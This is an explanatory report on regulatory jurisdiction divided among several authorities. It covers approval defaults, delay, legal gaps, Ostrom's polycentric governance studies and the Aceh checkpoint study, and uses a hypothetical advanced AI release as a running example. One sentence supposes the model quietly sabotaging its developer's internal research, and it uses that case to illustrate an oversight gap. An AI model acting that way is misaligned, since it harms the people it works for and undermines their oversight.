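# Divided regulatory jurisdiction: coordination, delay and gaps, and what they mean for the oversight of advanced AI

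## What it means to divide authority over one domain

Regulatory jurisdiction is divided when two or more public authorities hold legal power over the same domain, such as food, banking, air pollution or artificial intelligence. This is common. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe fifteen federal agencies with a part in American food safety and five in financial regulation, and find similar arrangements in virtually every sphere of social and economic regulation. Critics say that divided jurisdiction slows decisions and leaves some dangers that no authority addresses. Defenders reply that a second authority can catch what the first one missed. All of these results can occur, and which to expect depends largely on which authorities need another's agreement and on what the law allows until they get it.

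In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a new model of advanced AI, which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. A national cybersecurity agency has an interest in the model because it can find and exploit software flaws, a product-safety regulator because electronics firms plan to put it into household devices, and a data-protection authority because its training data include personal records. The state where the developer has its offices also has its own AI law.

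### Decision rights, overlap and gaps

A decision right is the legal power to set a rule, approve, inspect, investigate or punish. A legislature can give each of these powers to a different body. *Designing Regulation Across Organizations* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2021) lists nine governmental functions that can be allocated separately, including standard setting, permitting, inspection and enforcement. Some of the nine, such as funding and research, bind nobody and so involve no decision right. In the invented case, the product-safety regulator might write the standard for household devices, the cybersecurity agency alone might have the right to test the model, and the data-protection authority alone might have the right to impose a fine, so three authorities would oversee one model without duplicating each other's powers.

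Two or more authorities overlap when they hold decision rights over the same activity. Camacho and Glicksman apply a strict test: the authorities must share both the subject and the function. A body that sets standards for small businesses does not overlap with one that collects statistics about them. American antitrust enforcement meets this test because the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission can both pursue the same offence. However, the Department seeks criminal penalties and triple damages, while the Commission tends to seek orders about future conduct.

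A legal gap, the reverse of an overlap, is a harmful case over which no authority has power. A domain can have both gaps and overlaps, as American financial regulation did before 2010. Freeman and Rossi report that critics called it duplicative and also woefully inadequate, because several regulators could supervise one institution while certain nonbank firms escaped regulation. Congress had assigned powers by sector, so a firm that straddled two sectors had two regulators, and a new kind of firm could fall outside every sector.

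Authorities may also be equals, or one may sit above another. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for almost all American food except meat, poultry and processed egg products, which the Department of Agriculture regulates. These two national bodies are equals. When authority is nested, smaller jurisdictions sit inside larger ones, and the higher tier may set limits or step in. Under the Clean Air Act, as *Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2014) describes it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national air-quality standards and the states write plans for meeting them. If a state fails to submit an acceptable plan, the EPA may in limited circumstances adopt one itself. In the AI case, the three national authorities are equals but the state is nested, so the developer's lawyers would want to know early on whether national law can override the state's.

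Political scientists use the term "polycentric governance" for arrangements in which several formally independent decision-making centres take account of one another. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom studied such arrangements in their research on overlapping authorities.

### Joint approval, parallel powers and the default

Under joint approval, which Freeman and Rossi call concurrence, several authorities must all agree before something may go ahead. A company that wants to run a power line across federal land may need the consent of many regulators and land managers, any of which can block the project. Under parallel powers, each authority may act alone. Freeman and Rossi imagine an offshore drilling rig whose main regulator has failed to enforce its safety standards rigorously. The Coast Guard makes up for that failure when it inspects the rig and finds that it falls short of international standards.

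Many arrangements are neither of these. Freeman and Rossi point to the American border, where land managers, wildlife officials and law-enforcement agencies work on the same ground under separate statutes. No general rule makes each agency wait for all the others, but none can do its job well if it ignores them. Such authorities face a coordination cost, which is the time, staff and money that they and firms spend on making their decisions fit together. American food safety regulation, for example, involved 71 interagency agreements by 2010. A legislature can try to lower this cost by naming a lead authority to take charge of a shared case and requiring the others to work through it.

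Joint approval is known for causing delay, and whether it delays a company or the government depends on which of them the law requires to get approval before acting. In the power-line case, the officials must all agree before a company may build, so the company waits until they do. Camacho and Glicksman discuss the opposite case, in which several bodies must all agree before the government may regulate. The likely failure there is that the government does nothing, which leaves the company free to carry on.

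What separates them is the default, meaning what the law lets happen if no authority decides. If silence blocks an activity, slow regulators hold up the firm. If silence permits it, slow regulators leave the public exposed. For the AI developer and its four authorities, the possibilities look like this:

| | Silence blocks the release | Silence permits the release |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint approval** | All four must consent. The slowest sets the date, and one refusal is enough to stop the model. | All four must agree on a restriction. One hesitant authority keeps the model on sale. |
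| **Parallel powers** | Consent from any one is enough. The developer can go to the most lenient. | Any one may halt the release. The model stays on sale only if all four hold back. |

Giving a fifth authority a say makes release harder in the top-left and bottom-right cells and easier in the other two. The number of regulators alone is therefore a very poor guide to how strict or slow a system is.

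Blocking an activity can also harm people other than the firm. Camacho and Glicksman cite a finding that a double layer of approval made it difficult for new suppliers of face masks to enter the American market during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the people who needed masks presumably suffered too. A legislature can soften an approval requirement by setting a deadline after which silence counts as consent, but an overworked authority may then let through something it would have refused.

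### Measuring delay and gaps

The delay caused by dividing authority is the difference between how long a firm waits from its application to the last authority's decision and how long it would have waited under a single regulator. Researchers can't observe the second figure, so they have to estimate it, for instance from similar applications that needed fewer approvals, or from the same kind of application before and after a reform. Neither method counts projects that firms abandon before applying. Where an activity is allowed by default, the relevant delay is the time from the first good evidence of harm to the first effective action against it.

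There are two kinds of gap, and each needs its own measure. A legal gap is a possible harm that no authority has the power to address. Lawyers can find one by comparing the statutes with a list of possible harms, before any of them occurs. A neglected case is a harmful case that at least one authority could take up but none does. Reading the statutes does not reveal neglected cases, and the authorities' own files are a poor guide because they omit cases that nobody opened. To find them, researchers need to compare what the authorities did with an independent record of harms, such as hospital admissions or insurance claims.

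Suppose that a household device running the new AI model leaks its owners' medical details. The case is neglected if the data-protection authority, the product-safety regulator and the cybersecurity agency could each investigate but each leaves it to the others. If the model instead quietly spoils the developer's own internal research, no consumer product, personal record or break-in is involved, and the case falls into a legal gap unless the state's law happens to cover it. New legislation can close that gap, whereas the leak requires an authority with the staff and motive to use the power it already has.

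A problem can be neglected even when several agencies have authority over it, and some scholars think the overlap makes neglect more likely. Buzbee, who in 2003 called this problem a "regulatory commons", argued that having many potential regulators creates predictable incentives for inattention, even to widely recognised social ills. Freeman and Rossi cite a stronger claim by the legal scholar Jason Marisam, that abdication is the most common result when Congress gives two agencies the same task. They do not adopt this claim themselves, and think that redundancy sometimes turns out well and sometimes badly, and that it is hard to generalise.

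### Three dimensions

Complaints about "too many regulators" often combine several problems. Camacho and Glicksman separate them along three dimensions, each a matter of degree: how centralised authority is, how much it overlaps, and how far the authorities coordinate their decisions. These dimensions can vary independently. For example, two national agencies may share a task without coordinating, and fifty states with separate territories may coordinate closely.

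Reformers who miss this can choose a remedy for the wrong problem. In 2012 President Obama proposed merging six business and trade agencies into one department. The White House complained of duplication and wanted better coordination, but Camacho and Glicksman argue that the merger would have directly changed only how centralised the work was, and that the new department's four divisions would apparently still have overlapped. They make the same criticism of the intelligence reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Investigators had found that agencies failed to share information, and Congress responded by centralising some of the work under a new Director of National Intelligence. This criticism is more open to dispute, because putting one director over several agencies may be a way to make them share information.

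An AI developer could have any of three complaints. Its home state may impose rules that other states do not, which a single national rule would fix. Two authorities may require the same safety test, and one of them should drop it. Or the cybersecurity agency may order the developer to keep detailed user logs while the data-protection authority orders it to delete them, and the two need to consult each other. Because these problems differ, coordination arrangements and mergers of regulators are not interchangeable solutions.

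### Why legislatures divide authority

Some of the explanations Freeman and Rossi collect are unflattering to Congress. Members want the agencies their committees oversee to receive a share of any new power. Shared responsibility also lets members take credit for popular decisions and blame agencies that other committees oversee when something goes wrong. Congress may even divide authority to keep the President from controlling it, since reuniting it takes so much of a President's time and staff.

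Other motives for dividing authority look better. Different agencies know different things, and an industry has to spend more to capture several regulators than to capture one.

A third explanation is compromise. Freeman and Rossi explain it with a model from the political scientists McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in which the President, the House and the Senate bargain over vehicle emissions. Each cares about the strictness of environmental protection and the protection of established firms, so each one's favourite policy is a point on a plane. Each will accept any policy that lies closer to its own point than the status quo does, and a deal is possible where the three acceptable areas overlap. Suppose there are two existing agencies, one that favours the environment and one that favours the industry. Either agency acting alone would choose a policy outside the overlap, so the lawmakers will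 not give the job to either. If the agencies share the power, they have to settle somewhere between their preferences, and part of that range lies inside the overlap. Sharing the power is then better for all three lawmakers than doing nothing, and it saves the expense of creating a new agency. The agencies could still settle outside the overlap once they have the power, and Freeman and Rossi offer the model to illustrate why lawmakers might choose this course, not as a forecast.

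Authority is often divided without anyone having chosen to divide it. Congress adds powers over decades without working out how they will interact, and courts add more. In 2007, for example, the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as allowing the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases, which created a potential overlap between the agency's rules on vehicle emissions and the fuel-economy rules of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Such divisions last because committees, agencies and the groups that benefit all defend their share. Their origin still matters to a reformer, because Congress may welcome help fixing an accidental division but will resist losing one that serves its members.

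Farhang and Yaver (2016), in *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, measured how far significant regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008 divided authority. The average law delegated power to almost three executive agencies and had about two and a half clauses that gave more than one actor the same regulatory task. Farhang (2021), in *Legislative Capacity & Administrative Power Under Divided Polarization*, explains that their index of fragmentation combines three counts: the named actors with power to carry out a law's core regulatory functions, the federal agencies that share that power, and the instances in which several actors hold the same function under the same provisions. The index rose steeply over the period. It also tended to be higher when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, which fits the idea that Congress fragments power to restrain a President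 it distrusts.

Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, also found that the number of agencies per law has increased, and that more than 99 per cent of major laws from 1947 to 2016 delegate to agencies. *All Their Eggs in One Basket?* (2018) puts the average at 5.89 agencies across 386 major laws, about twice Farhang and Yaver's figure. The difference is probably because the 2018 study counts any agency with a role in carrying out a law, and includes laws on taxes and spending as well as regulation. The Revenue Act of 1948 relied on the Treasury alone, while the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 involved thirteen agencies. These two laws don't fit the explanation that divided government leads Congress to involve more agencies, because the first passed under divided government and the second under unified government. In the 2018 analysis, ideological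 distance between the House and the Senate predicts the number of agencies better than party control does.

Even the lower figure may understate what a firm faces, because a firm answers to all the statutes in its field at once. The counts also leave out the features that matter most for delay and neglect. Farhang and Yaver's index would rise by the same amount whether Congress gave each of the AI developer's three national authorities a veto or let each of them act alone. Farhang calls the net policy effects of fragmentation difficult to assess, "probably intractably so".

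## Ostrom's research on overlapping authorities

Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, married political scientists who led the "Bloomington School" at Indiana University, spent decades studying how well overlapping authorities perform, first in American cities and later among communities that share water, forests and fisheries. Elinor Ostrom received a Nobel memorial prize in 2009 for her research on the commons. The Ostroms argued that many authorities can work better than one under certain conditions, though people often cite them without mentioning the conditions. Most of their evidence concerns services such as policing, which differ from regulation in ways that affect delay and neglect.

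### Many governments as one system

Around 1960, a common complaint about American metropolitan areas was that they had too many governments. Cities, counties and special districts governed overlapping areas, and reformers wanted to merge them into one large unit, which Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called "Gargantua" in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. The three objected that reformers had condemned the existing arrangement without studying how it worked. The governments might compete, contract with each other, or take disputes to a common forum. If they did so in regular ways, they formed a polycentric system, but this had to be established case by case.

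The article, which Vincent Ostrom reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), begins with the point that no single set of boundaries suits every public service, because a playground matters to one neighbourhood and smog to a whole region. Pasadena suffered severe smog, but neither it nor any other city there was large enough to control the air over southern California. County pollution-control districts also proved too small, and the state then took on more of the work. A government can also be too large. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren wrote that under a single metropolitan government, which they called Gargantua, residents might wait two or three years for a street or sidewalk improvement, even when they were paying for it themselves. They gave no data for this, but it is a good reason not to assume that a single authority will act quickly.

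A small city can avoid part of the problem by buying services instead of producing them. Under the Lakewood Plan, which began when the city of Lakewood incorporated in 1954, new cities in Los Angeles County chose the services they wanted and bought them from the county, a neighbouring city or a private firm. The county even sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with its supporting services. Residents kept control of their local government, producers could be large enough to be efficient, and competition pressed the county to respond to its customers.

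However, the three authors thought competition was appropriate only where a service's effects stayed within the boundaries of the government that chose it. Pollution crosses those boundaries. A town that imposes costly controls on its own factories puts them at a disadvantage against factories in the next town, so each community, they wrote, excuses its own failure to act by pointing to the others' failure. The school's founding article therefore predicts neglect. The towns' situation resembles Buzbee's regulatory commons, except that each town controls only a piece of the problem, while any of Buzbee's regulators could take up the whole.

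Communities agree easily when costs and benefits fall evenly among them. Cities readily promise to help each other fight large fires, for example, because the next one could break out anywhere. When some communities would lose more than they gain, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought someone must be able to settle the matter and, if necessary, enforce the decision with sanctions.

### What the police studies found

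By the early 1970s several national commissions wanted to abolish small police forces. In *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform*, Elinor Ostrom (1975) went through their reports for evidence that small forces did worse and found mainly lists of departments with the number of officers in each. A 1967 presidential task force, for instance, was distressed that some forces near Chicago relied on part-time officers, but it had not checked how well those forces performed.

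Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker studied two small suburban police forces. East Chicago Heights had five full-time and four part-time officers, and Phoenix, Illinois, had seven full-time and thirteen part-time. Both served poor, mostly black communities, so the researchers compared them with similar black neighbourhoods inside Chicago, which the city's large professional force policed. Matching the neighbourhoods helps to separate the effect of the department from that of the place. The two small forces performed at least as well, although Chicago spent about fourteen times as much per resident on policing its neighbourhoods. Ostrom concluded that the small forces were more efficient. But two suburbs are a very small sample, and such similar results from such unequal budgets could also mean that money had little influence on what the researchers measured.

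Residents could see or report most of those things themselves. Early research found that small and medium-sized departments had lower rates of victimisation, faster responses and better ratings from citizens than large ones, according to the summary in *Community policing on American Indian reservations* (Crepelle, Fegley and colleagues, 2022). In a separate study of 29 departments around St. Louis, Ostrom and her colleagues found no positive relationship between the amount of entry training officers received and several measures of performance. That result undercut one of the task force's objections to part-timers, that they were less well trained.

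Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1976), in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery*, then studied how whole metropolitan areas divided police work. They sampled 80 areas in 31 states and found 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes. About half of the patrol forces had fewer than ten full-time officers, but together these small forces employed only 5 per cent of the officers. Abolishing them would therefore have changed little for most Americans, who already depended on medium-sized or large departments.

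Small police departments put a larger share of their officers on patrol than large ones did. Municipal departments with ten or fewer officers assigned nearly all of them to patrol, while those with more than 150 assigned 56 per cent. At ten in the evening, the median department of 5 to 20 officers had between a fifth and a quarter of its officers on the street, compared with about an eighth in the median department of more than 150. Specialised duties account for part of the difference, but large departments also had a smaller share of their patrol officers on the street at that hour.

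Larger or specialised units usually handled laboratory work, training and detention. Only 8 per cent of the 1,454 agencies did their own laboratory analyses, 11 per cent ran their own pre-trial detention and 15 per cent trained their own recruits. Eighty-three agencies did the laboratory work for all 80 areas, and nearly half of them were state bodies. Laboratories are expensive to equip, and a large unit can spread the cost over many users. Radio communications were an exception among the support services, since police departments commonly ran their own.

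The research gave little support to the reformers' charge of duplication, because forces that covered the same streets had usually split the work between them. In some small towns, the municipal police patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight and the county sheriff covered the rest of the night. State police often patrolled the freeways, and local forces stayed off them. About nine in ten patrol agencies gave or received emergency help across their boundaries. Half of those that both gave and received help were not part of any formal agreement, so a good deal of the coordination did not appear in statutes or contracts.

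In Nashville, fieldwork showed that a small police force was filling gaps left by a larger one, which the larger force's chief had not mentioned. The 1967 task force had interviewed the chief of the metropolitan force and reported that his officers took over most cases even in places with their own small police departments. Rogers and Lipsey later asked residents which force served them. In Berry Hill, a separate small city, 98 of 106 named the Berry Hill police alone. In neighbouring Woodbine, where only the metropolitan force had formal responsibility, 15 per cent said that the Berry Hill police had sole or joint responsibility. To find out why, Rogers and Lipsey rode along on patrol. According to Ostrom, they discovered that Berry Hill officers routinely patrolled beyond their boundary and sometimes answered the metropolitan force's calls, partly because all of that force's patrols left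 the streets for roll call three times a day.

One limit of the survey is that the number of officers on the street measures effort and is a poor guide to safety. Small departments could put almost everyone on patrol only because other agencies ran the laboratory and the jail, so their figures don't show that small units are better in general. The terms of their funding also required Ostrom and colleagues to leave out metropolitan areas that crossed a state line or had 1.5 million or more residents. Dividing the work may well be harder in areas that cross state lines, because police forces in different states answer to different legislatures and courts.

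### Groundwater and nested tiers

Water was a harder problem than police patrol because several cities in southern California pumped from the same underground basins, and any water one city took was unavailable to the others. Each city had a reason to keep pumping, even though all would be worse off when the basin ran low.

By 1961 the pumpers had taken their conflicting claims to the state courts, which settled them and so made much of the region's water policy. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren thought that local governments preferred courts to a higher level of government because courts left them more freedom. The parties defined the issues, the judge ruled on one case at a time, and California's courts were sympathetic to local self-government.

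But a lawsuit could only divide the existing water. To bring in more, Los Angeles built an aqueduct on its own and refused to share the water with neighbouring areas unless they joined the city. This provoked enough opposition to block any later scheme that lacked the neighbours' consent. When the region wanted water from the Colorado River, Los Angeles and the other cities negotiated through a league of cities and then created a joint water district. When the next state project came up, the district could not represent places outside it and the league could not represent water districts, so a conference under the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce took over the bargaining. Negotiations had to move to a new forum whenever the set of affected parties changed. The informal talks also worked only while nearly everyone agreed, because each official body still had to ratify the result.

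Elinor Ostrom later studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had made and enforced their own rules, sometimes for centuries. Other communities used up the resources they shared. In 1990 she set out eight design principles for lasting self-government. Crepelle and colleagues list them as clear jurisdiction, rules that fit local conditions, participation in decisions, monitoring by the community, graduated sanctions, ways to resolve conflict, outside recognition of the community's right to organise, and nesting within larger networks.

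The last of these principles matters most for divided authority. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a system of tiers in which decision-makers at every level can coordinate under shared rules. In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis (2016) concludes from Ostrom's work that a self-governing community is likely to last only within such a system, which gives it several ways to make decisions and resolve conflicts. As stated here, the principle does not specify when a higher tier should override a lower one. It also comes from places where the people who made the rules depended on the resource themselves, such as a fishery, whereas a regulator and the firm it oversees have no such shared stake.

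### When overlap should work

The 1961 article mentioned conditions for efficiency throughout its argument, and Vincent Ostrom (1972) grouped them into three in *Polycentricity*. The units of government must match the scale of the problems they handle, they must cooperate where joint action would benefit them all, and they need another way to settle conflicts that cooperation doesn't resolve. There is no particular reason to expect a system to be efficient if it lacks even one of these.

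He also admitted that the earlier article had seriously neglected a fourth requirement, which he took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Independent units can adjust to one another only within a general system of rules that somebody enforces. For example, Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker found that 30 states let local police officers chase a suspect anywhere in the state under at least some circumstances. Legislatures in those states, which have authority over local departments, set this rule, and it kept suspects from escaping pursuit by crossing a city limit.

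Another condition is the ability to adjust the rules. Baldwin and colleagues cite a comparison of two lobster fisheries over time. In Maine, fishers could change the rules in response to results. Fishers in Nova Scotia had less opportunity to do so, and the governance system there declined.

These conditions make the theory hard to test. If an observer decides that authorities "cooperated" only after seeing that things went well, every success supports the theory and every failure is put down to a missing condition. Some definitions also make success part of what they define. McGinnis's definition includes good outcomes, such as efficiencies of scale, among the features of a polycentric system, although he treats real systems as falling short of that ideal. In a fair test, the observer would record the conditions before looking at the results.

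Research on overlapping authorities also needs cases with the same formal structure. *Breaking bad* (Biddle and Baehler, 2019) compares the water systems of New York City, long an international model, and Flint, Michigan, notorious for its errors and neglect in the mid-2010s. Both began from the same federal division of authority, so no one could have predicted from the formal structure alone which would fail.

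### Where overlap went wrong

Policing was the school's best case, but it later became a troubled one. Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2016), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, accept that the Ostroms' fieldwork undermined the belief that only consolidation could work. But they cite later research which found that community policing, once widely adopted, was generally ineffective and often did not last. They attribute this to the interplay between federal, state and local agencies, which put federal priorities above local ones, militarised the police and weakened their partnerships with residents. If they are right, a department can remain legally independent and still follow another government's priorities. Vincent Ostrom made a similar point in 1972, when he wrote that a polycentric system requires that no one group of decision-makers dominate the rest.

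American Indian reservations are a more direct example of gaps. Depending on the reservation, the main police force may be federal, state or tribal. Authority over a crime can also depend on the offence, whether the offender and the victim were Indians, and who owns the land. Nineteenth-century land sales left many reservations as a checkerboard of tribal and state jurisdiction. According to Crepelle and colleagues, this has left agencies unsure which of them has authority and has let offenders escape tribal police by crossing a boundary. The pursuit laws that Ostrom's team found, by contrast, let police follow suspects across boundaries.

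Clear legal authority did not guarantee action either. In 1953 Congress began to transfer criminal jurisdiction over reservations from the federal government to certain states. Those states rarely used it because they had too little money and little incentive. In this report's terms, these were neglected cases, not legal gaps.

Crepelle and colleagues compared all three kinds of policing with the eight design principles and found that none complied. The failure of tribal policing is surprising because a tribe that contracts to run its own force can hire and fire its officers, but federal rules still limit which crimes that force can deal with. Crepelle and colleagues recommend more tribal autonomy and changes to the federal rules on jurisdiction, and do not conclude that one central force would be better. Their study can't show that these changes would reduce crime, because it has no reservation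 where policing follows the principles to compare with the others.

McGinnis, a critic from inside the school, lists six traps that polycentric systems tend to fall into, including coordination failures, excessive complexity and a bias towards small changes. Citizens may also struggle to work out which official to blame, which makes it harder to remove one who performs badly. He suggests that better services make up for these problems more often than people think, but he calls this an expectation.

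In the broadest check on that expectation, Baldwin and colleagues found 179 empirical articles published between 2006 and 2020 and examined the 112 that studied polycentric governance most directly. Many case studies reported more sustainable use of resources or a better capacity to adapt, often on the condition that the authorities had effective ways to coordinate. Other studies found arrangements that were ineffective or harmful. At least a dozen linked polycentric governance to higher transaction costs, which include coordination costs, and at least eight linked it to weak accountability. Baldwin and colleagues also describe how shared responsibility lets each authority leave the effort to the others, a concern the 1961 article had raised.

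A tally of this kind can't show how often divided authority fails, because researchers pick cases that interest them. Most of the studies also covered two years or less, which is too short to show whether an arrangement adapts. Baldwin and colleagues tried to compare causes and effects across the articles but couldn't, because many authors had not clearly identified their variables. They could establish that both good and bad results occur, but not what conditions lead to each.

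### What the theory predicts about delay and gaps

Almost nobody in this literature measured how long approvals took, but the two best-known bodies of evidence correspond to two of the arrangements described earlier. Police forces that cover the same streets hold something close to parallel powers, since either can answer a call without asking the other. The California water agencies needed joint approval to build an aqueduct together.

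The theory predicts that requiring joint approval causes delay. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren observed that negotiation among independent agencies gives each a veto, and their argument implies that agreement should take longest where one party bears the burden and another gains. Baldwin and colleagues found some support for this. A handful of studies of European water governance reported that including more participants improved legitimacy but could add costs and delays, and others described multiple vetoes that slowed decisions. However, the 1961 article also described local governments that set aside their differences because they feared the state legislature would otherwise decide for them. A credible outside decision-maker should therefore speed up agreement, even if it seldom has to act.

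That force may be much weaker when regulators are deciding whether to approve a company's project. The water agencies would all have run short of water if their talks had failed, but a regulator loses little by withholding its consent, because the delay mostly hurts the company.

Predictions about gaps depend on the kind of gap. A legal gap should appear where a problem covers a larger area than any existing jurisdiction, as Pasadena's smog did. An authority is likely to neglect a problem when acting is expensive and benefits another authority's residents, or when it has been given a power without the money or motive to use it. A second authority is more likely to provide backup when it is already nearby, can act without permission and has its own reasons to care. The Berry Hill police met the first two conditions, and presumably the third, since trouble in Woodbine could easily spread a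 few streets.

The theory's case for competition does not extend to approvals. Residents could compare police forces because they saw the patrol cars and knew how long help took to arrive, but few people can see the accidents a careful regulator prevents. If a company can take its product to the most lenient of several authorities, any harm may also fall on people whom that authority does not serve. That would violate the 1961 article's condition for safe competition.

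## Delay when every authority must agree

Joint approval can slow a decision even when no authority opposes it. Any authority might refuse, the decision must wait for the slowest review, and each authority has reason to ask for more than it would if it were deciding alone. The arithmetic is simple, but evidence from real permits is much harder to interpret, mainly because difficult projects involve more authorities.

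### The odds of seventy agreements

In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky tried to explain why a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California, achieved so little. They counted 70 clearances, meaning points at which some participant had to agree before the programme could go on. If the clearances are independent, their probabilities multiply, so a 99 per cent chance of agreement at each one gives the programme about a 49 per cent chance of getting through all 70. At 95 per cent per clearance, the overall chance is about 3 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is about 1 in 1,600.

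Many federal programmes succeed, although this model implies that success should be very rare, so the model must leave something out. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) describes how the political scientist Bowen dropped the assumption that clearances are independent. Officials notice what other officials have done, so a few early agreements can make later ones more likely. Suppose the first clearance has a 95 per cent chance, and each later one has a 99.9 per cent chance once all the earlier participants have agreed. The chance of obtaining all 70 is then about 89 per cent.

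Bowen also pointed out that people persist after a refusal. If a programme's managers can try a second time for each clearance, at the same 95 per cent odds, the chance of success per clearance rises to 99.75 per cent and the chance for the whole programme rises from 3 to 84 per cent. They can also bundle clearances. If they group them into ten packages, each with a 95 per cent chance of acceptance, the programme has a 60 per cent chance of success.

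Alexander found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the original model, and the replies also rely on invented numbers. The calculation is still a useful warning about how fast small risks add up, but it doesn't estimate how often joint approval fails. Asking an agency a second time may also help less than the calculation implies. For example, a wildlife agency that objects to a dam because the turbines would kill fish will object again unless the developer changes the design.

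A manager who repeats refused requests also trades some of the risk of failure for delay, though the added delay may be small. If each request has a 95 per cent chance of success, a manager who repeats every refused request until it succeeds needs about 74 requests on average to obtain 70 clearances. If each request takes a week and the manager makes them one at a time, refusals add less than four weeks to a wait of 70 weeks, so most of the delay comes from making the requests one after another.

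### Waiting for the slowest review

Suppose that the AI developer from the earlier example needs the consent of all four authorities, and that each review takes three months on average. Assume too that the reviews are independent and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews finish early and a few take much longer. Under this distribution, an unfinished review takes another three months on average, however long it has already lasted.

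If each authority waits for the previous one to finish, the developer waits 12 months on average. If all four start together, the average is 6.25 months. On average, the first review finishes after three-quarters of a month. With three left, the next finishes a month later, the third a month and a half after that, and the last after another three months.

Even the parallel reviews take more than twice as long as the average single review, because the release has to wait for the slowest. All four finish within three months only about 16 per cent of the time. This delay occurs because review times are unpredictable. If every review took exactly three months, all four would finish in three months.

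A fifth authority would add three months if the authorities reviewed one after another, but only about 18 days if they reviewed in parallel. The delay can therefore depend more on whether authorities work at the same time than on how many there are.

Real reviews are rarely independent, because a badly prepared application slows all of them. This matters little when the reviews run in parallel, since the delays overlap, but in a sequence the same flaw delays the developer four times. Parallel reviews lose some of their advantage, however, if one authority demands a change and the others then have to review the product again.

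### Why each authority asks for too much

Besides being slow or unlucky, authorities may have an incentive to demand too much, as the economists James Buchanan and Yong Yoon showed in 2000. In their example, a car park has two owners, and a driver needs a permit from both. *Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition*, by Parisi, Schulz and Klick, restates the first owner's payoff as *x*₁(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two owners' prices. The term in brackets is the share of the car park that drivers fill, which shrinks when either owner charges more.

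For example, suppose that 100 drivers would park if it were free, and that each dollar added to the total price drives away ten of them. A single owner would charge $5, attract 50 cars and earn $250. Two owners could agree to charge $2.50 each and split the same revenue. But if one of them raises its price to $3.50, ten drivers leave, and that owner's revenue rises from $125 to $140 while the other's falls from $125 to $100. Each owner is tempted to raise its price because the other bears part of the loss.

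If the owners set their prices independently, each does best to charge half of what remains after subtracting the other's price from $10. The only pair of prices at which neither wants to move is $3.33 each. The same reasoning applies to larger numbers of owners:

| Owners whose permit a driver needs | Price each charges | Total price | Cars parked | Combined revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 50 | $250 |
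| 2 | $3.33 | $6.67 | 33 | $222 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $8.00 | 20 | $160 |

With four owners, each charges less than a single owner would, but drivers pay more in total and the owners together earn less. Similarly, an official who looks at only one authority's demands could find them modest and miss how much the authorities demand in total.

Parisi and colleagues prove a more general version for two regulators who must both consent. They assume that the regulators are alike, that each has a single best level of demand, and that each one's demands reduce the other's payoff. Each regulator raises its demands until a further increase would no longer benefit it. At that point, a further increase would still hurt the other regulator, so both would gain if each asked for a little less. The problem disappears if they coordinate perfectly.

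The car park is an awkward comparison because honest regulators do not sell permits for profit. Parisi and colleagues therefore allow the payoff to be a regulator's success in its mission. The result then holds only if the regulators' missions conflict, though Parisi and colleagues think the intuition still applies as long as the missions do not fully coincide. In the AI case, the cybersecurity agency might ask for two more months of testing and the data-protection authority for a long audit of the training data. Each gets more of the information it cares about, and neither considers the delay the other has already imposed on the developer. If both wanted the best overall decision and knew what the other was asking, they would ask for less.

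The same paper cites China and Russia in the 1990s as support. Chinese leaders could remove local officials whose excessive demands hurt growth, while the Russian government mostly could not, and China's private sector grew much faster than Russia's. This fits the model, but the two countries differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence for it.

Landowners, as well as regulators, can hold vetoes. Wiseman's *Expanding Regional Renewable Governance* (2011) examines this problem in large wind and solar projects. One proposed wind farm in California would have covered more than 15,500 acres, with parts controlled by private owners, the federal Bureau of Land Management, a state land commission, a tribe and San Diego County. Economists call this an "anticommons", in which so many people can exclude others from a resource that it goes underused. Wiseman argues that these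 sites also suffer from Buzbee's regulatory commons, since many bodies can block a project but none takes the lead in planning where projects should go.

### Checkpoints in Aceh

*The Simple Economics of Extortion* (Olken and Barron, 2009) is the most careful test of the incentive to ask for too much. It studied bribes paid by truck drivers on routes to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh. A driver had to get past every checkpoint, so each officer had something close to a veto. Between November 2005 and July 2006, local surveyors rode along on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments. Drivers usually paid about a dollar or less at a checkpoint, sometimes in cigarettes. Bribes and protection money came to about $40 a trip, or 13 per cent of the trip's cost.

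A peace agreement ended a long civil war in Aceh in August 2005, and the government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from the province. On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, the average number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 31 at the start of the study to 2.5 at the end. The road continues through North Sumatra, where troop numbers did not change and the number of checkpoints stayed at about 12. If officers in North Sumatra started charging more, it was probably because drivers were now paying fewer officers in Aceh.

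For each 1 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints on the whole trip, officers in North Sumatra raised the average bribe by between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent. Drivers had reported stopping at about 90 checkpoints before the withdrawal, and they stopped at about 18 afterwards. Olken and Barron calculate that this 80 per cent reduction cut checkpoint payments by only 51 per cent on their lowest estimate of how strongly officers responded, and by closer to 30 per cent on their higher estimates. A reformer who removes one veto should therefore expect the remaining veto-holders to take back part of the gain.

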